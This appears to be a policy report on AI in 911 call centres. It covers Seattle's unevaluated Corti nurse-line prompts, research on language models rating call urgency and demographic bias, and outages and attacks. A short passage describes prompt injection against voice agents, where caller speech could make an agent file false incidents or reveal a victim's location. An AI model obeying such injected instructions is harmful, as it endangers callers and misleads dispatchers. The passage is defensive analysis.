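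Sayre nevertheless told the symposium that the department had "validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to use it on calls about more serious conditions. Safety would matter more on those calls, and neither the increase in transfers nor the unchanged variation is evidence that the system is safe.

### Were they the right patients?

The increase shows that dispatchers changed what they did. It doesn't show whether they chose well, as these invented figures illustrate:

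| | Before prompts | After, if the extra patients were well chosen | After, if some were not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers to the nurse line | 1,000 | 1,320 | 1,320 |
| Patients who could safely wait | 980 | 1,300 | 1,240 |
| Patients who needed an ambulance promptly | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Share of transfers that were unsafe | 2.0% | 1.5% | 6.1% |

Transfers rise by 32% in both cases. The nurse line becomes slightly safer for each patient in the first case, but in the second, four times as many people who need an ambulance are waiting for a nurse to order one.

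The department couldn't tell these cases apart with the information it had. In May 2026, Lombard said it had no measures to share of how the AI affected patients. The city also does not know how long nurse-ordered ambulances take. Nurses can send a caller back to the Fire Department for an immediate response, which officials describe as an important safeguard. AMR says nurses rarely do this. That could mean dispatchers choose suitable patients, or that nurses, who can't see the patient either, miss the same warning signs.

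To find out, the city would need to record, for each call, whether the software prompted a transfer, what the dispatcher did, what the nurse decided and when any ambulance arrived. It would have to link that record to the patient's condition when a crew or hospital first examined them, and to any admission or death in the following days. No crew saw the patients who stayed at home, so the city would have to call them back or search hospital and death records. It would also need the same information about callers whom dispatchers did not transfer, or it would miss people who were sent an ambulance but could have waited.

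Part of this already exists. The University of Washington Department of Emergency Medicine's *Data system gives EMS leaders real-time insight into 911 response* (2026) describes a tool, built with the Fire Department and a city data team, that links dispatch data to paramedics' patient records. Researchers have used it to cut data preparation for cardiac arrest studies from months to weeks. The largest gap is AMR's arrival times for nurse-ordered ambulances, which the city could request.

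Linked records would reveal how transferred patients fared, but not whether they would have fared better without the prompts. For that, the department could copy the Copenhagen trial's design and hide a random half of the prompts. Suppose that, among patients the software flags, the share who urgently need care but wait over an hour is 2% with prompts hidden (p₁) and 3% with prompts shown (p₂). For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, each group would need about

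7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)² ≈ 3,800 calls

If the software flags about as many calls as dispatchers now transfer, Seattle could finish such a trial in about a year.

### Disclosure and the surveillance ordinance

Two months after the newspaper began asking, the department confirmed that it had given callers no notice and held no public review. Beekman's investigation appeared about two weeks later, on 14 June 2026.

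Corti had advertised the partnership for years and mentioned real-time prompting in its 2024 press release. The Urbanist, a local news site, had listed a Fire Department test of Corti on non-emergency calls among the city's 42 AI pilots. But callers could hardly have learned from either source that software was helping to decide whether they got an ambulance.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued that anyone wrongly sent outside the 911 system has a right to know how it happened. He added that people can't avoid the software by going elsewhere, because they ring 911 out of necessity. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist at the same university, thought there was too little information to tell whether the AI helped or harmed callers.

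*In Seattle, 911 Uses "AI" to Process Your Calls* (Bender and Muldowney, 2026) argues that the city should end the contract, or at least be open about how the software reaches its suggestions. Bender and Muldowney worry mainly that speech technology works less well for people with some accents or disabilities, and for people who are upset. They concede that the nurse-line prompts avoid one common problem, which is that the technology often gets street names wrong. It is not publicly known whether Corti has tested its Seattle software on these groups.

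The legal dispute concerns a 2017 city ordinance that requires a review, and the council's approval, for technology that observes or analyses people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice. The city never assessed the Corti prompts under the ordinance. Jevan Hutson, a privacy lawyer who directs a technology law clinic at the University of Washington, could not see how the software had avoided a review.

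The department's reasoning is hard to establish. According to The Next Web, a spokesperson told GeekWire that Corti is not surveillance technology because it doesn't store call audio or identify callers, but GeekWire's article contains no such statement. If that is the department's position, it is debatable. An ordinance about observing or analysing people could cover software that analyses calls without recording them, and the 2019 agreement gave Corti access to actual calls for training. However, 911 centres have recorded calls for decades, and the software is meant to sort medical requests, not to watch anyone. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

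The city has since reviewed a different Corti product much more openly. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), dated 31 August, covers a six-month pilot of an app that transcribes conversations between paramedics and patients. Crews tell patients about the app before starting it, and patients can refuse. A crew member checks the transcript and then the extracted details before copying anything into the medical record. The assessment does not cover the 911 prompts, although a bad prompt could do harm before a crew reaches the patient.

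Offering every 911 caller the same choice would take up time in an emergency. But the department could describe the software on its website, and dispatchers could tell callers when transferring them that they may ask for an ambulance instead. Lombard promised openness about AI from now on. The City of Seattle's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) Program* requires staff to buy AI through approved channels with AI-specific checks, and Mayor Katie Wilson's office plans to set up a process for reassessing tools that earlier administrations authorised.

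### The council hearing and the call for a pause

On 8 September 2026, the council's public safety committee questioned fire officials. Scoggins stressed that dispatchers make the final decision, and said the system had too few units for a rapidly rising number of calls. Councilmember Rob Saka welcomed the dispatchers' role and said that humans must stay involved "end to end in the journey", according to KIRO 7's *Humans must be in the loop* (2026).

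Scoggins also acknowledged that the department does not track calls after transferring them. The chief said these are lower-level emergencies and "they are now out of our system". That assumes the calls were transferred correctly, which the department could check by tracking them. Bob Kettle, who chairs the committee, replied that residents want to know whether help is coming and how soon, and would not distinguish between the city and its contractor.

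Kettle's priority after the hearing was to track waits for nurse-ordered ambulances and perhaps restore a time limit, as some other cities with nurse lines have done. AMR would have to agree to a limit, because the five-year contract it signed in September 2025 keeps the exemption. Scoggins said the department had not yet asked AMR to do so. A limit would protect patients whether or not a dispatcher had transferred them on the software's advice, and it would have covered Hogan.

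Officials told the committee that the University of Washington was evaluating the AI program, but Beekman reported no details of the method or timetable. No results appear to have been published by early December. The choice of evaluators matters because Sayre, the department's medical director, has publicly praised the software and is also a professor at the university. It is not known whether Sayre is involved in the evaluation.

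When the 2019 memo became public in November, experts called on the department to suspend the AI until it had completed a public evaluation, according to EMS1. Shutting the software down completely would remove a tool that may be keeping ambulances free for sicker patients, and would stop the collection of data about it. The department could instead hide the software's suggestions from dispatchers but keep logging them. Dispatchers would go back to deciding for themselves which patients could wait, and evaluators could compare their decisions with the software's suggestions.

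## How well do language models judge the urgency of calls, and do they treat callers alike?

Language models agree fairly well with clinicians when given a complete, tidy description of a patient, but much less well when judging a conversation still in progress. In the main test of equal treatment, 11 models rated invented police calls. Changing a person's described religion, sex or race made almost no difference when violence was under way, but it shifted some ratings of ambiguous calls, such as a report of a man leaving a bag at a station.

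No centre described so far is known to let a general-purpose language model set the priority of emergency calls. The closest case is a voice agent on a non-emergency line, which judges urgency crudely when it decides whether to transfer a caller. In the review by Lee and colleagues, only two of 18 medical dispatch studies relied mainly on a language model, and both used invented cases. The review does not cover police centres or products that vendors have not described in journals.

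### Two ways to get a rating

A general-purpose model needs only a written prompt, not past calls from the centre. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told the model that it was assisting a 911 centre, gave it definitions of five priority levels and the call transcript, and asked it to name one level. The levels come from the Police Priority Dispatch System, the police counterpart of the MPDS script.

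| Level | Meaning | Score in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| ECHO | A specific immediate danger that needs staff who would not normally respond | 5 |
| DELTA | Officers must go at once, because a crime is in progress or has just happened, or someone may be violent | 4 |
| BRAVO | A past crime, a minor hazard or a possible danger that nobody witnessed | 3 |
| ALPHA | A routine report or follow-up | 2 |
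| OMEGA | No officer needs to attend, and staff can take a report by phone | 1 |

A locally trained model, like the Copenhagen one for cardiac arrest, learns from the centre's own records. According to Spangler and colleagues, the Swedish tool for choosing which waiting patient gets the next ambulance uses 2,367 pieces of information, including 861 possible answers to the nurses' questions and 1,432 words and word pairs that often appear in staff notes. During training, software works out from past patients how each piece changes the chance of an outcome such as hospital admission.

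The Swedish tool produces probabilities, which researchers can check against what later happened to patients. But a centre that asks different questions would have to retrain it before using it, and the Swedish team updated it twice in under four years. Its predictions scored between 0.583 and 0.746 on a scale where 0.5 means ranking patients no better than chance and 1 means ranking them perfectly.

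A general-purpose model can work at any centre from the first day and interpret phrases that rarely appear in local records. However, a one-word answer does not show how uncertain the rating is, and the company that supplies the model can change it.

Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, added 40 similar past patients, with their urgency ratings, to the model's prompt. On records from a Korean hospital, the share of correct ratings rose from 52% to 72%, even though the examples came from a different hospital. A call centre could try this with its own past calls, but the model might copy the mistakes in them.

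### Tidy cases and unfolding conversations

Without examples, the same model was right on 79% of cases from an American triage handbook but only 52% of the Korean records, partly because real records are less clear-cut than cases written to teach a rule. So a high score on written scenarios probably overstates how well a model would do on calls.

In one of the two language model studies in the review by Lee and colleagues, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, picked the most urgent of four types of ambulance request. The model agreed with paramedics 76.5% of the time, and 93.8% of the time when the paramedics were unanimous. Random guesses would have agreed about 25% of the time. The lower figure is more relevant because dispatchers need the least help with choices on which every paramedic agrees.

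A call-taker can't wait for the complete story. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested six models on conversations between nurses and emergency department patients. Another language model had written 425 of the conversations, and clinicians had written 50. The researchers stopped each conversation at five points and asked for a rating on a five-level scale. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

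kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The formula weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a rating two levels off counts four times as much as a rating one level off. Three clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.929, while the best model scored 0.295. This means the clinicians' weighted disagreement with the reference was 7–11% of that expected by chance, and the best model's was about 70%.

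The models did considerably better on completed records than during conversations, when they relied on the patient's first complaint and failed to take account of later answers. That would be dangerous on a 911 call in which a woman first reports that her father has fallen and only later mentions that he isn't answering her. Emergency department conversations differ from calls, but callers also reveal important facts one at a time.

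Results on real conversations are more encouraging, though only for less urgent patients. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* reports that several models reliably rated urgency from unedited emergency department conversations, without vital signs. The test left out the two most urgent of the five levels, so it can't show whether the models would recognise a patient close to death.

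#### Following a guideline

Models can also rate too many cases as urgent. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the short notes that nurses use for telephone triage. The models over-triaged up to 44% of cases when simply asked for a decision. ALLMTS instead has the model choose the nurses' guideline that fits the problem and answer its questions one by one, and the guideline then determines the outcome. On one subset of the notes, this cut over-triage from as much as 50% to 2% or less, while under-triage stayed low.

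The researchers work for the company that developed the system, and the excellent result comes from notes that someone had already written. But the design lets a supervisor find the question that the model answered wrongly. The model also only has to match a caller's words to the guideline, because doctors and nurses have already decided there how urgent each set of answers is.

Models asked directly may also underuse the top of the scale, since Lee, Shang and their co-authors found that models tended not to give patients the most urgent level. A model that puts most patients in the middle would rate sprained ankles as too urgent and cardiac arrests as not urgent enough, even though its average rating could look about right.

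### AI callers and AI dispatchers

In *DispatchMAS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) had one AI agent play the caller and another the dispatcher. They built cases from 50 hospital records and ran each case with two kinds of caller, such as a relative and a bystander, for a total of 100 conversations. After each turn, a classifier chose one of 32 complaints, or "lack of information" if it was too early to tell. The system then added the instructions for that complaint to the dispatcher's prompt. The dispatcher could also contact simulated police or fire services.

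Four doctors rated the conversations and judged that the dispatcher agent contacted the right services in 94% of cases, gave advice in 91% and told the caller to ring back if necessary in 97%. The doctors differed significantly on whether the agent had contacted the right services, so the 94% depends partly on who rated which cases. They were not asked whether the agent had judged the urgency correctly.

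The simulated calls were also easier than real ones. Every caller gave the address "123 Main Street", according to the journal version of *DispatchMAS* (2026). The reported response time of 1.8 seconds in life-threatening cases is an estimate from the number of utterances, not a measurement of the software's speed.

The journal version adds a test with callers who spoke limited English. The researchers told the caller agent to use short phrases, make grammatical mistakes and sometimes misunderstand. They found no significant difference from fluent callers, but each group had only 40 calls. A test this small would reliably detect only a large gap, such as a fall from 91% to about 67% in the share of callers who got advice. All the calls were in English, so the test did not involve translation.

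The 2025 version concluded that the results supported using the system to train dispatchers and as a basis for live decision support. The journal version is more cautious and says that any use beyond simulation depends on trials with real calls.

Training is the more established use. In *Sim911*, Chen, Chason and colleagues (2024) describe AI callers that Nashville's 911 centre used in four training classes. In traditional training, each of 12 trainees practises 60 calls with two experienced colleagues, which takes 84 hours of the colleagues' time. Sim911 draws on local addresses, the centre's protocols and 11,841 recorded calls. In a user study, 90% of participants rated it at least as effective as training led by people. If an AI caller invents an implausible detail, a trainee may learn something wrong, but no real caller is waiting for help during the exercise.

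### How to audit a model for bias

A centre can't test for bias just by comparing the average priority of calls about different groups, because the calls may differ in other ways. Guey and colleagues instead compared pairs of calls that were identical except for one detail:

1. Write a short 911 call.
2. Copy it and change only the detail under test.
3. Put the same greeting and closing words around both versions.
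4. Ask the model to give each version one of the five levels.
5. Repeat with other greetings and closing words.
6. Turn the levels into scores from 1 to 5 and subtract the average for the second version from the average for the first.

Here is an invented pair, based on one of their 15 scenarios:

| With the detail | Without it |
|---|---|
| "Hi, can you hear me? I'm at the subway station. A man in a turban just put his backpack down by the ticket machines and walked off fast. Okay, that is all." | "Hi, can you hear me? I'm at the subway station. A man just put his backpack down by the ticket machines and walked off fast. Okay, that is all." |

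If the model rates the first version DELTA (4) and the second BRAVO (3), the gap is +1. Five scenarios tested signs of Muslim identity, five tested sex and five tested race. The researchers ran each version 30 times on each of 11 models, in English and Mandarin Chinese, collecting 19,800 ratings.

The pairs do not isolate religion or race perfectly. The researchers treated a turban as Islamic dress, although many men who wear one are Sikh. In the race scenarios, they compared "a Black man" with a man whose race the caller did not mention, so some of the gap could come from adding any description. A comparison with "a white man", or with a harmless detail such as "a man in a blue jacket", would help to test this.

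### Where the ratings changed

Six of the scenarios described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a street fight. The average gap, ignoring its direction, was 0.015 of a level in these six and 0.207 in the other nine. All 34 combinations of model, scenario and language with a gap of at least half a level came from those nine. Irrelevant details have more influence when the facts of a call don't settle how urgent it is.

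A model can give the same rating regardless of the suspect's appearance and still misjudge the urgency of the call. The researchers wrote a hostage scenario with confirmed casualties as an example of ECHO, but they report that every model rated it DELTA, one level lower, whatever the suspect looked like. All of these ratings may therefore have been too low. The bias test does not measure accuracy, so a model that rated every call DELTA would pass it.

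The table gives the average gap across the 11 models for some of the ambiguous scenarios. A positive number means the detail raised the priority.

| Scenario | Detail tested | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag left at a subway station | Man appears Muslim | +0.385 | +0.227 |
| Man standing near a monument for 30 minutes | Man appears Muslim | −0.233 | −0.261 |
| Caller followed home at night | Caller is a woman, not a man | +0.267 | +0.368 |
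| Caller followed home at night | Follower is a Black man | −0.220 | −0.110 (not significant) |
| Drunk man harassing people outside a bar | Man is Black | +0.116 | +0.062 (not significant) |
| Neighbour with bruises after screaming | Neighbour is a woman, not a man | +0.091 | +0.202 |

Some of the gaps for religion and race are negative, whereas all of them should be positive if the models had simply absorbed stereotypes about dangerous Muslim or Black men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the man at the monument 1.67 levels lower in English, and two levels lower in Mandarin, when he appeared Muslim. This is possibly because companies train models to avoid prejudice, and a model may overcorrect by discounting the whole report, but the audit can't confirm this.

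The average gap between men and women was about twice as large in Mandarin as in English, while the average gap by race was about half as large. A centre that tested a model only in English would have missed much of the difference between men and women. These figures compare the gaps within each language, so they don't show whether a call in Mandarin gets a lower priority than the same call in English.

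The models also differed greatly. DeepSeek V3.2 had the largest average gap, 0.269 of a level, and Llama 4 Maverick the smallest, 0.033.

The statistical evidence is weaker than 19,800 ratings suggest. The researchers used each of ten sets of greetings and closing words three times, with a setting that removes nearly all randomness from the models' answers, so the 30 ratings in each group are close to ten ratings counted three times. The low randomness also means that changing "Hello, yes, okay" to "Hi, can you hear me?" was sometimes enough to change a call's priority.

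#### Sex and race in hospital triage

Lee, Shang and their co-authors used a similar method on emergency department records, with 12 combinations of sex and race for each patient. Three of the seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, rated women as significantly more urgent than men when asked for an immediate answer. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning first, the difference was no longer significant in GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Sonnet, but it remained in Claude 3 Haiku. This change to the prompt is easy to make, but longer reasoning takes time during an emergency call.

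### Who is harmed by a gap

Calls move between urgency levels in whole steps, so an average gap of +0.385 would result if 385 of every 1,000 such calls moved up one level. For a call about a bag, a move from BRAVO to DELTA would send officers immediately to look for a man the caller has described as Muslim. If the bag is harmless, the man may face a frightening encounter with armed police, and someone else may wait longer for a patrol car.

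Under-triage mainly harms the caller. In the English version of the call about being followed home, the priority fell when the caller described the follower as a Black man. A woman who gave the police a fuller description could therefore wait longer for help.

The gap alone doesn't show which rating is wrong. If an unattended bag should be rated DELTA, a model that rates it DELTA only when the man appears Muslim is rating everyone else's bags too low. To find out, a centre would need experienced staff to agree on the correct level for each scenario before the test.

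### How consistent are people?

Human call-takers also make many mistakes. In *A comparison of two emergency medical dispatch protocols with respect to accuracy*, Swedish staff handled 1,293 simulated calls. They chose the correct priority 55% of the time with one protocol and 48% with another. They recognised 83% of the most urgent calls with the first protocol but only 54% with the second, so the choice of protocol can matter a great deal even without AI.

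People have the same trouble with ambiguous calls as the models do. Guey and colleagues describe in more detail what appears to be the analysis of over 500,000 calls that Transform911 cites, in which the dispatcher's classification matched the responding officer's for 93% of incidents in progress and 83% of others. They also cite Gillooly, who found that call-takers differ substantially in how much risk they see in the same type of call, and that their judgement affects how officers perceive the scene. An inflated rating can therefore make an encounter more dangerous after officers arrive.

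Human dispatchers also show racial bias. In work by Pandey, cited in the same paper, their bias was towards greater urgency, the opposite of the models' bias. Nobody appears to have given the same paired calls to both models and call-takers, which would be the fairest comparison.

A centre can test a model on thousands of calls before using it, which is an advantage over call-takers. But a biased model could affect every call at every centre that uses it, not just the calls that one person answers. Training on local records could also pass the call-takers' biases on to the model.

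Serious human errors are so rare that only a large trial could show that a model reduces them. *Preventable deaths following emergency medical dispatch* examined 94,488 Danish callers to whom staff did not send an ambulance with lights and sirens. Of these, 152 (about one in 620) died the same day, and some would have died however fast help came. A trial would need about 29,000 such callers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate. The studies of language models described here used at most a few thousand cases.

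### From written scenarios to live calls

In nearly all of these tests, the models received clean text. On a live call, they would receive a speech recogniser's output, including its mistakes with accents. Lee and colleagues describe a French study of simulated medical calls in which Whisper had a word error rate of 35.8%, and a model trained on similar calls still had a rate of 16.1%. A bias test on clean text would miss any difference caused by the software transcribing one group of callers less accurately than another.

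Most of the tests also compare models with another person's rating. If nurses tend to underrate how ill a certain kind of patient is, a model that does the same will score well. Spangler and colleagues avoided this by using vital signs to measure how ill patients were. Once they took their tool's risk score into account, neither age nor sex helped to predict this, so the tool showed no sign of consistently underrating how ill older people or women were. The check did not cover ethnicity or language.

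The audit of 11 models did not vary age, but a centre could add it with the same method. The researchers have published their scenarios and code. Testing one model takes 1,800 ratings, so a centre could add local scenarios and repeat the audit whenever the supplier changes the model. Repeat audits matter because several of the companies have already released newer models than the ones tested.

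## What happens when the technology goes down or is attacked?

When dispatch software fails, call-takers usually keep answering 911 calls and write the details on paper. No published explanation for the recent outages described here lists an AI tool as a cause. But adding AI makes a centre depend on more suppliers, any of which can fail, and if a voice agent stops working, all its calls go back to staff at once.

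### What an AI tool depends on

A call-taker with a telephone needs electricity, the phone network and a radio link to the crews. A voice agent also needs an internet connection, a cloud company's computers, a speech recogniser and often a language model from another supplier. If it files reports, it needs an interface to CAD, the dispatch software, as well. Suppose four such services each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently. The agent works only when all four do, which is

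0.999^4 = 99.6% of the time

One service at 99.9% is down for about nine hours a year, and the chain of four for about 35.

One fault can stop several services at once. On 20 October 2025, a failure at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia cut off users of ChatGPT and many unrelated services, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025). A backup AI supplier would not have helped an emergency call centre if both its suppliers ran on the affected computers.

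What a centre loses depends on where the tool sits:

| Tool that stops | What staff lose | What they can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Voice agent | The calls it would have finished | Answer them, if the line still reaches the centre |
| Live transcript and keyword alerts | Text and warnings on the screen | Listen to the caller |
| Translation | Instant translation | Add a telephone interpreter |
| Urgency alert | A second opinion | Ask the usual questions |
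| Interface to CAD | Automatic entries in the incident record | Type the details in |

An advisory tool can fail without anyone noticing. The software in the Copenhagen trial did not process about a quarter of the calls. Since staff may be reassured when no alert appears, the screen should show clearly when the software isn't running.

### Recent outages

Outages are common, with or without AI. According to EMS1, 88% of centres in the 2025 NENA and Carbyne survey reported at least one outage in the past year, up from 75% a year earlier. These figures don't distinguish a brief loss of one program from hours without 911.

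On 11 July 2025, many people across Pennsylvania could not reach 911 for more than eight hours (WPSU, 2025). The state's preliminary analysis attributed the outage to an operating system defect and found no sign of a cyberattack (Pennsylvania Emergency Management Agency, *Shapiro Administration Provides Update on Intermittent NG911 System Outages*). Pennsylvania runs four copies of its call-routing system in two data centres. Extra copies protect against a fire or a power cut at one site, but they may all contain the same software defect.

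On 15 June 2026, 911 calls in nearly a dozen Washington State counties stalled or arrived without the caller's location, according to Hoodline's *Statewide Glitch Scrambles 911 Across Washington Before Lines Come Back* (2026), an AI-assisted local news report. Some lines recovered within about two hours, and service was back statewide by the next morning. Officials gave no cause at the time.

Both states had moved to Next Generation 911. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr said the agency had seen more major outages during the transition (*Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, 2026). The FCC's draft order *Improving Next Generation 911 Reliability and Interoperability* (2026) explains that the new networks collect calls from large regions and carry them over long distances, so a single fault can affect many more people than a fault in a local telephone exchange would have.

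These outages create a problem even for voice agents that work reliably. Officials in Washington told people who couldn't get through to 911 to ring their local non-emergency line or go to a fire station. Pennsylvania advises residents to save their county centre's non-emergency number for the same reason. During a 911 outage, an agent set up for noise complaints could therefore be the first to answer callers reporting heart attacks and house fires. A centre needs a quick way to switch the agent off or have it first ask every caller whether someone is in danger.

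### When a voice agent stops

If an agent normally finishes a share d of the calls to a centre, the number that staff must answer rises by

d / (1 − d)

when it stops. For an agent that finishes a third of calls, the increase is 50%. At the 71% that Motorola Solutions reports for San Diego's non-emergency line, staff would get almost three and a half times as many calls from that line as usual. On a line with up to 400,000 calls a year, that is about 780 more each day. A sheriff's spokesperson told GovTech that the agent "doesn't touch 911 at all". That is true of the telephone lines, but dispatchers used to answer both, and some of the extra calls could fall to them again.

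The first minutes of an outage would be worse than the average, because people whose calls were cut off would redial. Amazon had a similar surge in demand during an outage in October 2025. It traced the outage to a fault in DNS, the internet's address directory, which left programs unable to find one of its databases. When the database came back, so many programs tried to reach it at once that Amazon had to limit their traffic, according to Boston University's *RESOLVED* (2025).

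A storm can bring a rush of calls and cut off the internet at the same time. The power cut described in the Independent Tribune's *Emergency assistance* led about 600 people to ring one non-emergency line within two hours. If each call took three minutes, 15 people would have to talk without a break to keep up.

Calls can return to staff only if the telephone line still works. Arlington County moved the non-emergency number itself onto Amazon's cloud, according to Kane. If only the AI fails, the system could send every caller to the queue. If the cloud service that answers the number fails, callers may not get through, and some will dial 911. It is unclear whether Amazon's October outage affected Arlington. Nine days later, a faulty configuration change at Microsoft disrupted its cloud for just over eight hours, according to Willing (2025), in *Microsoft Azure Outage After AWS Crash Exposes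 Weak Link in Customer Service*. The disruption affected a service that Microsoft's contact-centre product relies on.

### Working by hand

Centres practised in older methods can manage without computers for a while. During a global IT outage in July 2024, Phoenix dispatchers used pen and paper to send officers and ambulances, as *9-1-1 Dispatch Centers in Ariz., Alaska Disrupted by Global IT Outage* describes. In Pima County, Arizona, call-takers wrote callers' details on cards that the centre always keeps ready, and staff later entered the details into the computer system, according to the Arizona Daily Star.

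Working on paper is slower because, without CAD, the dispatcher has to find the closest crew and track every unit by hand. If this lengthened each call from three minutes to four on the same day that a voice agent handling a third of the calls failed, staff in the earlier queueing example would go from 60 calls an hour to 90. The work would rise from enough for three people to enough for six, so six call-takers would have no slack and the queue would keep growing. A centre that has practised for each failure separately could still be unprepared for both at once.

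### Floods of calls and synthetic hoaxes

In a telephone denial-of-service attack, someone places so many calls that real callers can't get through. In October 2016, a link shared online made iPhones dial 911 repeatedly. Police in Surprise, Arizona, received more than 100 hang-up calls within minutes, according to the Maricopa County sheriff's office. In the 2025 survey, 9% of respondents reported this or another kind of cyberattack, but the figure doesn't separate the two.

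Synthetic voices could make a flood of calls much harder to handle. If staff recognise a silent or recorded call within 20 seconds, 200 such calls an hour take up slightly more than one call-taker's time. If each call sounds like a frightened person and lasts three minutes, they occupy ten call-takers. A voice agent on the non-emergency line could absorb some of these calls, but if distressed callers can easily get past it to a person, automated callers can too.

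In "swatting", someone falsely reports violence so that armed police rush to an address, and one convincing call can be enough. In 2023 the technology site Motherboard reported that a paid service called Torswats was doing this across the United States with a computer-generated voice. A Californian teenager whom reporters linked to the service later pleaded guilty to federal charges. Prosecutors counted more than 375 hoax and threat calls, though it isn't clear how many used a synthetic voice. CISA tells centres to plan for deepfakes and for spoofing, in which a caller fakes their number or identity, but it doesn't describe any incident.

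A call centre's AI tools may make a hoax more persuasive. A transcript leaves out the flat tone or odd pauses that might make a call-taker suspicious. Software that links reports of the same incident could also group several calls from one hoaxer, and staff might mistake them for reports from independent witnesses.

Call authentication helps detect faked phone numbers. The caller's phone company attaches a digital signature to the call, and the receiving network checks it. The caller may still be lying even if the signature is valid. Older networks can't carry signatures, so a missing one is no reason to reject a 911 call.

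Like other alerts for rare events, software that detects synthetic speech can produce mostly false alarms. If 100 of a million calls are synthetic hoaxes, a detector that catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would also flag about 10,000 genuine calls, so fewer than 1% of its warnings would be right. Some of the wrongly flagged callers could be people with disabilities who speak through a computer. A warning might therefore justify ringing the number back or looking for a second source, but not delaying help.

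### Manipulating the voice agent

A language model receives both the centre's instructions and the caller's words as text, so it can treat something a caller says as an instruction, a problem security researchers call prompt injection. CISA warns that attackers may target AI systems that have design weaknesses, but it doesn't describe a case at a call centre.

The damage an attacker could do depends on what the agent can do. An agent that only texts links might send a caller the wrong page. One that files reports in CAD, as AVA can, might create a false incident, and one with access to earlier calls might reveal where a victim of domestic violence lives. Telling the model to ignore malicious requests is a weak defence, because it may not follow that instruction. It is safer to give the agent no access to other people's records and have a person approve anything that would send a unit. New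 Orleans' crash tool avoids this risk because it isn't a language model.

### Attacks on dispatch software

Ransomware encrypts an organisation's files so that criminals can demand payment for restoring them. Staff may shut down healthy systems to stop an attack spreading, even before anyone knows what kind of attack it is, and these shutdowns can cause much of the disruption.

Early on 7 August 2026, malware reached the 911 routing and police and fire dispatch systems in Suisun City, California. The city's network is designed to shut itself down when it detects an intruder, and dispatchers moved to the Solano County centre, according to TechSpot's *A California city just declared an emergency* (2026). Officials said emergency calls continued without interruption. They had not identified the malware as ransomware. City Hall did not fully reopen until September, according to CBS News' *Suisun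 City fully reopens City Hall weeks after malware incident* (2026).

On 16 November 2026, the supplier CrossWind warned Vermont of a possible security incident in Valcour, the system that handles dispatch and records for nearly all of the state's police agencies. The state helped take it offline, according to DysruptionHub's *Possible cyber incident disrupts CrossWind dispatch system in Vermont* (2026). Officials said 911 was unaffected, but dispatchers in Windham County worked with paper, radio and phone, which the sheriff called less efficient. As of 19 November, officials had not said whether an intruder got in. According to Solsaa's *Emergency responders turn to pen and paper during cyberthreat-related outage* (2026), responders were still using pen and paper on 4 December, and the state was looking for a new system.

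Three Vermont police departments also lost their online reporting pages. A voice agent that texts callers a link to such a page would have sent them a broken link.

### Who holds the recordings

A centre that doesn't use AI may keep its recordings on its own equipment, but with a voice agent or live transcription, the audio and text can also pass through the vendor, the speech recognition company, the model provider and the cloud host. Each may keep copies or logs. CISA advises centres to list what data they have and how it is used, encrypt it and limit access to people who need it. A list that covers only the main vendor would miss any copies or logs held by the other companies.

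Contracts determine whether vendors may train on the calls. A ban on training models for other customers, like the one Corti describes in Seattle, can still allow a vendor to train on a centre's calls for that centre's own system. Such a ban also doesn't specify how long the vendor keeps the recordings, or whether it must delete them when the contract ends.

A breach at a shared supplier can expose data from many agencies at once. Valcour stores case reports and call documentation from across Vermont, and by 19 November officials had not said whether anyone had stolen data. If someone steals a recording of a caller describing an overdose or an assault, the caller can't undo the exposure. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security judged that personal data stolen in ransomware attacks on emergency services "poses a persistent criminal threat to victims", according to KSL's *911 service provider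 Lumen blames 911 outage on installation of light pole*.

Transcripts also change what people can learn from a public-records request. State laws differ on whether 911 recordings are public. Someone looking for a name in 10,000 calls once had to listen to the recordings, but can now search the transcripts in seconds. The centre has to remove private details from the text as well as the audio, and a transcription error could attribute words to a caller who never said them. If the vendor holds the only copy, the centre needs a contractual right to retrieve it in time to answer the request.

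### Which defences have worked

The best evidence for a tested backup comes from Oregon, where routine patching in January 2024 broke the computer-aided dispatch (CAD) system that four centres shared. The centres switched to a backup CAD system for about a day and a half, with no effect on the public, according to Clackamas County's *Local CAD system service for 9-1-1 dispatchers restored* (2024). The county gave no dispatch times, so small delays could have gone unreported.

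In August 2026, ransomware shut City Hall and the core city network in Fort Scott, Kansas, but public safety systems were on a separate network and stayed online, according to *Fort Scott restores systems after ransomware attack* (Topping, 2026). Connecting an AI tool to CAD can weaken this protection by creating another route between the dispatch system and the internet. A centre can reduce the risk by letting the tool submit draft reports through a narrow, monitored connection, without general access to the system.

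Using different software can matter as much as using a different place. In July 2024, a second emergency centre in the same building as Pima County's kept working because it didn't use the affected program.

Moving to the cloud removes some risks and adds others. Fairbanks, Alaska, decided to move its dispatch service to the cloud after an earthquake disrupted it for four hours in 2024, according to Route Fifty's *Alaska city turns to cloud to enhance emergency dispatch services* (2025). Nashville instead plans to add a cloud backup to its CAD system, according to Nashville Department of Emergency Communications' *Nashville DEC Adds New Layer of 911 Resiliency* (2025). The NENA and Carbyne report predicts that centres will routinely handle calls through two or more clouds. Carbyne has a commercial interest in this prediction because it sells cloud call-handling, but the prediction fits the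 lesson of October 2025, provided that the clouds don't depend on the same underlying service.

Drills without AI are comparatively cheap. A centre could switch off its voice agent for an hour on a quiet morning, then on a busy evening with extra staff, and measure how long callers wait. It could also have call-takers work without transcripts or prompts. New recruits need this practice most, since they may never have handled a call without them.

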